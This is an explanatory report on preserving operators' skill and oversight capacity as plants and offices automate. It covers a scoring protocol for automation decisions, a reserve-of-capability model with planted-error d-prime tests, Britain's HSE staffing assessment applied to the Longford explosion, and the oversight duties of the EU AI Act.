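Designers of new automation rely heavily on a plant's records, but the records may omit the problems that operators prevented. Suppose a veteran operator opens a valve slightly on cold mornings because a sensor line tends to freeze. Nothing goes wrong, so nobody files a report. An engineer reading the records could conclude that the system never needs manual adjustment and automate it without allowing for frozen lines.

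Veterans can identify such interventions before they retire. They also know which equipment tends to fail together and which tasks taught them how the process behaves. The plant might still automate those tasks, but it could first plan another way to teach what operators learned from them. If it waits until the veterans have retired, it may not find out what knowledge it has lost until the automation fails.

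Designers should not rely on the veterans alone, since veterans may defend a habit that modern equipment makes unnecessary. Designers can check the veterans' claims against plant data, or use a simulator to reproduce the situation the veterans describe with the proposed automation running. The veterans can then say whether the automation responds correctly, and their successors can try to take over from it.

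### A protocol for deciding what to automate

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, offer a formal way to include lost knowledge in the decision. They work at the AI laboratory of the bank Santander and designed the protocol for financial services. It gives each risk a score from 0 to 1 instead of a price in money. An employer takes a job through these steps in order and stops at the first one it fails:

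1. Automation has to bring a net benefit of at least 15 percent. Otherwise, a person keeps the job.
2. The risk of losing tacit knowledge has to be below 0.70. Otherwise, a person keeps the job.
3. The risk to resilience, the organisation's ability to cope when the automation fails, has to be below 0.70. Otherwise, a person keeps the job.
4. The regulatory risk has to be below 0.70. Otherwise, AI does the work and a person supervises.
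5. The risk to trust and morale has to be below 0.70. Otherwise, AI assists and a person decides.
6. A weighted average of the four risks has to be below 0.60. Otherwise, AI does the work and a person supervises.

The tacit-knowledge score is:

score = 0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality

Codifiability is how much of the job's judgement people could write down. Irreversibility reflects how long the knowledge takes to acquire and whether only a few people have it. Criticality reflects the harm an error would do and how much other work depends on the job. In one example, a senior job that needs five years of experience and a high level of judgement has a codifiability of 0.41, an irreversibility of 0.44 and a criticality of 0.64. Its score is 0.4 × (1 − 0.41) + 0.3 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.64, or about 0.56, and it passes step 2.

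The resilience score combines three other risks. It rises if there is no manual fallback, if the automation cannot detect new kinds of threat, and if many other automated systems depend on the job. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues apply the whole protocol to four invented but typical office jobs:

| Job | Deciding score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | Weighted average 0.10 | Automate |
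| Sorting incidents by urgency | Resilience risk 0.82 | A person keeps the job |
| Coaching managers | Trust and morale risk 0.83 | AI assists, a person decides |
| Senior architecture review | Tacit-knowledge risk 0.80 | A person keeps the job |

The protocol also assesses whole processes, since several individually harmless decisions can together leave nobody able to do the work. It gives a warning if automated tasks make up at least 80 percent of the working time, unless regulations require a person to take part in one of the remaining tasks. This exception is a mistake if the aim is to preserve oversight capacity, because legally requiring a person's presence does not ensure that the person can take over.

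#### Untested assumptions

Nobody has yet published a test of whether the protocol leads to better decisions. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues say they are comparing it with past automation decisions but have no results. Colleagues at the laboratory agreed on the weights and thresholds among themselves, and nobody has measured whether two people would score the same job alike. In three of the four examples, raising the threshold by 14 percent would not change the result, though a stable result could still be wrong.

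Some of the assumptions also fit poorly with what is known about skill loss. In the protocol, the risk to resilience falls by 0.02 a year as AI becomes more reliable. But at the Finnish accounting firm, people stopped practising because the software was reliable. The form also records whether a manual backup exists but not whether anyone can still carry it out, and none of its scored questions cover when the experts will retire.

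The protocol's review could also come too late to give a job back to a person. In the protocol's projection, the tacit-knowledge risk rises by 0.03 a year as AI takes over routine cases, so the senior job that scores 0.56 today would reach 0.71 in five years and fail step 2. An employer can automate such a job now and has to review the decision only when the score is due to cross the threshold, by which time the expert may have retired.

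The questions are still useful if an employer asks them before the experts leave. To find out whether the scores are useful too, researchers could score past cases, such as the Finnish firm's, using only what managers knew when they decided to automate. The scorers should not know how each case turned out.

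## How much human capacity to keep, and how to test it

An employer that expects people to take over when automation fails has to decide how much skill to keep. Gan and Gan propose a way to calculate that amount and a test of whether an organisation has it.

A plant's *reserve* is its operators' unaided ability to catch a particular kind of error at the moment the automated checker that usually catches it stops working. In a power plant, the error might be a drifting level sensor, and the checker a diagnostic program that compares sensors. If the program stops working, the operators have to spot the drift themselves.

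### Calculating the reserve

In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation's capability changes from one period to the next, for example from year to year, like this:

capability next period = *q* × capability now + newly effective training and practice

Here *q* is the share of today's capability that survives. If people lose a tenth of it each period, *q* is 0.9.

Training takes time, so a plant that starts training people on the day its checker fails gets no help from them at first. If new training first counts *L* periods after the failure, the plant has to manage until then with the people it has. Its reserve must be at least:

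reserve = requirement ÷ *q*^(*L* − 1)

In Gan and Gan's example, *q* is 0.9, *L* is 4 and the requirement is 1. The plant has to cover four periods, starting with the one in which the checker fails. Its capability shrinks by 10% three times over those periods, so the reserve must be 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.372.

| Periods since the failure | Capability, starting at 1 | Capability, starting at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
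| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

A plant that has exactly enough skill on the first day falls short one period later. To last until help arrives, it must start with 37 percent more skill than it needs.

Gan and Gan chose these numbers to keep the arithmetic simple and did not base them on data. They also assume that the failure lasts the whole time, that no one is already in training, and that people don't regain skill by doing the work by hand. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the plant needs a smaller reserve. For example, if technicians can repair the checker in a week, the operators have to cover only that week.

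### Adding retirement

Gan and Gan point out that departures lower *q*, but they do not work through an example. Suppose 7 percent of a plant's operators leave each year, as happened across American nuclear plants in 2022. Suppose also that those who stay lose 5 percent of their skill each year because the automation does the work. The surviving share is then:

*q* = 0.93 × 0.95 = 0.8835

If replacements take four years to become useful, the plant needs a reserve of 1 ÷ 0.8835³, or 1.45 times the requirement. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

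| Assumptions | *q* | Reserve needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stayers lose 5% of their skill, nobody leaves | 0.95 | 1.17 |
| 7% leave, stayers lose nothing | 0.93 | 1.24 |
| Both | 0.8835 | 1.45 |
| Both, but replacements take two years | 0.8835 | 1.13 |
| Both, and leavers have twice the average skill | 0.817 | 1.83 |

The 5 percent is a guess, and the four years is a plausible assumption, since licensing alone can take two. The main calculation assumes that the people who leave have average skill, which is probably too optimistic when they are retiring veterans. If they have twice the average skill, the plant loses 14 percent of its capability each year through departures alone.

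Adding up skill across people can also hide a weak crew. A plant might have enough skill in total but too little on its night shift, and its best operators cannot help if they are off duty when the checker fails.

The 45 percent margin depends most on the assumption that the plant has no trainees on the way. A plant that loses 11.65 percent of its capability each year could start enough trainees every year to replace that loss. They would keep arriving after the checker failed, so the plant would need no margin above the requirement. Steady recruitment is probably easier to arrange than a large surplus of skilled operators, but it has to begin years before anyone knows that the automation will fail.

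### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

If a checker catches nearly every fault, an operator who gets better at finding them adds little on an ordinary day, so an employer who weighs the cost of practice against its benefit will pay for less of it. Managers at the Finnish accounting firm did not realise that skills were fading, but managers in Gan and Gan's model foresee the loss and accept it because the checker saves more than the skill is worth to them.

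Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differed only in the quality of their checkers. Each organisation bore the full cost of the errors it missed and chose the amount of practice and training that minimised its total expected cost. After a long period of normal operation, the checker failed.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
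|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

While the checker works, detection is 86.8 percent with the least informative checker and 99.3 percent with the most informative one. When the checker first fails, detection falls to 75.0 percent with the least informative checker and 21.5 percent with the most informative one. People with no training in the task would catch about 13 percent, so the organisation with the most informative checker has kept very little skill.

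These results come from a simulation, not from real organisations, and they depend on numbers that Gan and Gan chose. People in the simulation lose 15 percent of their capability each period, and the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time. Training starts to take effect in the next period, which is why the organisation with the best checker recovers so well. If each period stood for a month, reactor operators would take much longer to recover.

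The result also requires human skill and the checker to be substitutes. In the model, they are substitutes if people wrongly flag more than about 2.3 percent of good cases, or if the working checker would catch at least half of the errors with little human skill to help it. Some tools instead make expertise more valuable. For instance, a display that reveals an odd pattern in pressure readings is most useful to someone who can interpret it, so an employer that bought one might have reason to train its operators more.

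#### Whether a weak reserve is a mistake

Over a long simulated history, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors despite its weak reserve, while the one with the worst checker misses 15.0 percent. It does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3 percent and the other misses 23.0 percent. If every missed error did the same harm and errors were no more common during failures, it would make sense to keep only a weak reserve.

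In a power plant, errors may well be more common during failures. The flood at Fukushima disabled the crew's displays and the reactor's cooling at the same time. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation that ignores this possibility will keep too small a reserve. Failures can also be so rare that their frequency can't be reliably estimated from a plant's own history, which makes the expected cost hard to calculate.

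The alternative is to set a minimum standard that applies whenever the checker fails, however unlikely that is. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of always being able to catch at least half of the errors. With the two weaker checkers this costs nothing extra, because the organisations already keep enough skill. With the best checker it adds 0.106 per period, or about 15 percent, to a cost of 0.701. In the model, an employer that uses the best checker and meets the standard therefore pays 0.807, still well below the 1.203 it would pay with the intermediate checker.

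An employer that bears only part of the harm has less reason to pay for a reserve. With the intermediate checker, an employer that bears 30 percent of the harm catches 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50 percent. This is a good argument for regulation, since a serious accident at a chemical plant or reactor would harm many people besides its owner.

A plant that can shut down safely or has a second, independent checker may need little or no human reserve. Operators can also investigate more readings that look only slightly suspicious. In the simulation, letting people wrongly flag 20 percent of good cases instead of 5 percent raises detection at the best-equipped organisation from 21.5 to 50.6 percent when the checker fails. The extra false alarms are worth accepting if each one means a short walk to look at a gauge, but not if it means shutting down a reactor.

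### Testing people with planted errors

Real faults are too rare to show how good a crew is at finding them, so Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in cases that experts have already verified. A power plant could add a slow sensor drift to some recordings of normal running, then have operators judge each recording without the checker.

To score the test, Gan and Gan use *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), a standard measure of how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart:

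*d′* = *z*(share of faulty recordings caught) − *z*(share of good recordings wrongly flagged)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50 percent, about 1.282 for 90 percent and about −1.645 for 5 percent. An operator who catches 90 percent of the faults and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good recordings therefore has a *d′* of 2.926, compared with 0 for someone who guesses.

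*d′* measures an operator's skill separately from their caution. Suppose an operator catches 50 percent of the faults and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good recordings. If the same operator becomes more suspicious and flags 20 percent of the good recordings, they will catch about 79 percent of the faults. Their *d′* is 1.645 both times. Managers who looked only at the faults caught would think the operator had become much more skilled.

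Gan and Gan measure capability by the square of *d′*, because independent sources of evidence add up on that scale. They subtract 0.25 for what people could detect without training in the task. Catching half of the errors with 5 percent false alarms takes a capability of 2.46, and catching 90 percent at the same false-alarm rate takes 8.31. The higher target requires about 3.4 times as much capability, so a plant should be careful about promising its regulator that staff will catch 90 percent of errors.

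#### How many recordings a reliable test takes

A small test can give a very misleading score. Gan and Gan use a standard approximation for the uncertainty in *d′*. For an operator whose measured score is exactly 2.926, it gives these results:

| Faulty recordings | Good recordings | Standard error of *d′* | Likely range of the true detection rate, at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.27 | 77% to 97% |
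| 100 | 400 | 0.20 | 81% to 95% |
| 400 | 400 | 0.14 | 84% to 94% |

The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. With 200 recordings, a plant could not tell whether an operator misses one fault in thirty or nearly one in four. Adding 300 good recordings helps more than adding 300 faulty ones, because the operator rarely raises false alarms and measuring such a small rate precisely takes many good recordings. A reasonable minimum is 100 faulty and 400 good recordings.

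At five minutes each, 500 recordings would take one operator about 42 hours. Ten operators could split them in just over four hours each, but the result would measure the group as a whole and could miss one very weak member. Speeding up the recordings would save time but also make a slow drift easier to see.

The test can reveal a large gap, such as the difference between catching half of the errors and 90 percent, but it is poor at detecting one year of skill decay. With 100 faulty and 100 good recordings, the intermediate organisation's squared *d′* would have a standard error of about 0.8, but would fall by only 0.37 in a period without practice. A plant would have to pool results from many people or wait several years to detect such a decline.

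A plant can also estimate *q* by repeating the tests. Retesting the same people after a period with little practice shows how fast their skill fades. To include departures, the plant also has to count as lost the capability of everyone who has left since the first test. Otherwise it would underestimate its losses, particularly if its veterans had just retired.

#### Testing the checker too

The same recordings can show whether people use the checker well. The intermediate organisation's *d′* is 1.645 without the checker and 2.993 with it, so the checker adds 6.25 to the square of *d′*. The tester can compare this gain with the checker's own squared *d′* when it works alone. If the checker scores 6.25 alone but adds only 3 when a crew uses it, the crew may be deferring to it instead of combining its evidence with their own. The shortfall may also arise because the crew and the checker rely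 on the same evidence, or because the checker shows only "pass" or "fail" without a level of confidence.

Retesting the checker on recent recordings can show that it has become worse without anyone noticing, perhaps because the plant has changed since its designers set it up. Operators who rely on such a checker need their reserve of human capacity before anyone reports a failure.

Gan and Gan also propose an experiment to find out whether checkers cause people to lose skill. An employer would introduce the checker to its teams in random order and test how well everyone works without it, both before and after it is introduced. Some randomly chosen teams would also get extra training. Comparing teams that had the checker with teams still waiting for it would separate its effect from other changes over the same months, which the Polish colonoscopy study could not do. The experiment would need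 many teams, so a single plant could not run it alone.

Planted errors test people only on the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. Gan and Gan's score measures only detection, not speed, diagnosis or manual control.

### The British staffing method

Around 2000, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, noticed that chemical companies were cutting their operating crews. It feared that the remaining staff could run the plant normally but not handle an emergency. Conlin and Brabazon (2001), in *Assessing the Safety of Process Operation Staffing Arrangements*, explain that British law requires companies with major hazards to show that their safety arrangements, including staffing, are adequate. Few companies had a practical way to do this.

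*Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) describes a method that HSE commissioned for this purpose. Assessors choose a set of possible incidents and work out whether the crew could detect each one, diagnose it and bring the plant to a safe state in time. These three tasks closely match supervising, diagnosing and taking back control.

The incidents should range from a minor upset to one that triggers the emergency plan for the surrounding area, and include the worst cases for harm and for workload. For each incident, the assessors specify where everyone is at the start and how quickly the danger grows. They may have to repeat the exercise for nights and weekends, when fewer people are on site.

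They then answer yes-or-no questions arranged in eight decision trees, three about detection and five about diagnosis and recovery. One tree begins by asking whether somebody is always in the control room. If not, the assessors find out how long the operator can be away, whether an incident could get out of control in that time and how an alarm would reach the operator. If nothing would alert the operator, the arrangement fails. The trees rest on six principles:

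- Skilled operators supervise the process continuously.
- Operators have few distractions, such as phone calls and nuisance alarms.
- The information they need is correct, easy to find and easy to understand.
- Communication between the control room and the plant is reliable.
- Anyone else they need can arrive in time.
- During an incident, operators can concentrate on making the plant safe while others do jobs such as calling the fire brigade.

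In another part of the assessment, assessors rate factors such as training, teamwork and fatigue on "ladders" that run from poor to best practice. On the bottom rung for training, colleagues teach newcomers informally. Near the top, every operator regularly practises responding to major incidents in a simulator or a tabletop exercise. On the top rung, the company also reviews its training whenever it changes the process or the staffing.

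The method shows where a crew is too small or badly organised, but does not calculate how many people a plant needs. A plant that fails the assessment may not have to hire anyone, since it might be able to move a task to someone else or improve its alarms. Before changing its staffing, a company should assess its present arrangements and revise the planned ones until they score at least as well. After the change, it should assess the new arrangements again within six months. The group doing the assessment needs about 45 minutes for each incident and an hour for each ladder.

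In one trial, the assessors examined a unit where a single operator worked at night. They found it unclear how anyone would notice an alarm or a toxic gas leak if the operator collapsed. A separate hazard study had recently found the same problem, which gives some reason to trust the method. However, the trials covered only a few incidents at each site. They tested whether people could use the method and whether its findings were credible, but not whether plants that pass have fewer accidents.

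Fewer people can sometimes do the job if the control room is good enough. Brabazon and Conlin describe simulator experiments with nuclear crews of different sizes. In a conventional control room, a larger crew did better because the extra person could gather readings, but in a highly computerised one the extra person made little difference. However, the computerised control room increased the crew's workload, especially for small crews, although its suppliers had assumed it would do the opposite.

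The method has remained in use. HSE's *Human factors* web page lists it as essential guidance for assessing staffing before and after a change. The Energy Institute's *Safe Staffing Arrangements* (2004), a guide to using the method, reports that companies with major hazards already used it widely but wanted advice on automated plants. The guide added a ladder for these plants.

For a plant that is losing its experts, the method's main weakness is that it measures little of what each operator can do. The decision trees assess whether someone could reach the controls in time, and the training ladder rates the training programme. If a newly qualified operator replaces a retiring veteran, the score may not change, because the plant still has the same number of people, the same alarms and the same training programme. Testing the new operator with planted errors would show whether they can find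 a fault.

### Applying the method to Longford

Three years later, Conlin and O'Meara applied the method to the Longford gas plant, using evidence staff gave to the Royal Commission on the 1998 explosion. They concluded that the plant fully met none of the six principles, although it partly met the one on continuous supervision. It also failed every ladder they could assess.

The control-room operator had to answer phones, record sickness and manage the roster as well as watch the plant. On the morning of the accident, the operator also helped test alarms at a pumping station 80 kilometres away. When the operator needed help, a colleague out on the plant was ten minutes away, which was too long. The shift handover had taken less than ten minutes, even though the process had many problems, and the outgoing operator did not mention that one alarm was still active.

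After the explosion, the operator had to leave the control room and run towards the fire to reach an emergency shutdown switch. Heat and smoke kept him from the other switches. He also called for ambulances and treated casualties, while the noise made it hard to communicate.

This is useful evidence that the method covers problems that mattered in a real accident, but weak evidence that it would have prevented one. Conlin had helped develop the method and already knew the outcome. The Commission had concentrated on what went wrong, which Conlin and O'Meara acknowledge may have made the plant look worse. They had too little evidence to assess any single incident from start to finish, so they compared the plant with the six principles instead of using the decision trees. They could not assess the two ladders on fatigue.

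An assessor visiting Longford in 1997 would probably have noticed the flood of alarms and the distractions, because they would have made any incident harder to handle. The danger from a stopped oil pump would have been much harder to notice, because somebody would have had to include a stopped pump in the set of incidents, and the operators did not know it was dangerous. Planted errors have the same limitation, so a company needs a proper hazard study before it uses either method.

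### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to Gan and Gan's summary, Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively and be aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

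These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set two new start dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices

The earlier date applies to AI in critical infrastructure, where the duties had been due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The earlier date is therefore more relevant to power plants and electricity grids, but the duties will not cover all their automation. A conventional level controller is probably not an AI system under the Act, and a chatbot that only helps staff find documents is probably not high-risk.

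The two methods would help a company show that it meets these duties, but they measure different things:

| | Gan and Gan's tests | British staffing method | Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How well people detect a given error unaided | Whether a crew can detect, diagnose and recover in time | The system's design and the overseers' competence, training and authority |
| Standard | Detection and false-alarm rates that the organisation chooses | Pass or fail for each incident, and a rating on each ladder | No score or detection rate |
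| Loss of skill and staff | Part of the calculation | A new assessment after staffing changes | No stated method for maintaining competence |

Gan and Gan criticise the Act for not specifying how people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone would verify that they can do the work when the AI is unavailable. The criticism is fair, because the Act could require each organisation to choose a detection rate and test it, even though a law that covers hospitals, employers and power grids could hardly set one rate for all of them.

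Overseers also need more than competence. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, cite four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control and the motivation to do the job properly. Article 26 covers power and knowledge fairly directly by requiring authority, competence and training. A planted-error test measures knowledge, but operators who know they are being tested may be far more motivated than they would be on a quiet night shift.

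The organisation also has to decide whom to test. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct individual outputs as they appear from people who look for gradual changes in the system over many tasks. The two groups would need different tests, because a control-room operator might need to spot one false reading within minutes, while an engineer might need to notice that the system has been making slightly worse decisions for a month.

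#### Gaps for existing systems and machinery

The amended Act exempts many systems already in use. If a system is on the market or in service before the relevant start date, the high-risk duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. Further units of the same model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This exemption does not account for changes in staff. Suppose a private power company installs an AI control system in 2027, and everyone who once ran the process by hand retires by 2032. Because the system's design has not changed, the oversight duties would still not apply, even though the company has lost much of its ability to manage without the system. Nuclear and chemical safety rules would still apply, and those may be stricter.

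AI in machinery will come under separate rules, which the European Commission has to add to the EU's machinery regulation by August 2028. The amendment requires the Commission to reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, but does not list Article 26 among the provisions to carry over. The rules could therefore require that people be able to oversee a machine without requiring its owner to assign people competent to do so.

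The amendment also softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations that supply or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to help staff learn about it, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of knowledge. The change spares small businesses some paperwork, but an employer still needs to establish that anyone who may have to take over from an automated controller has reached a particular level.
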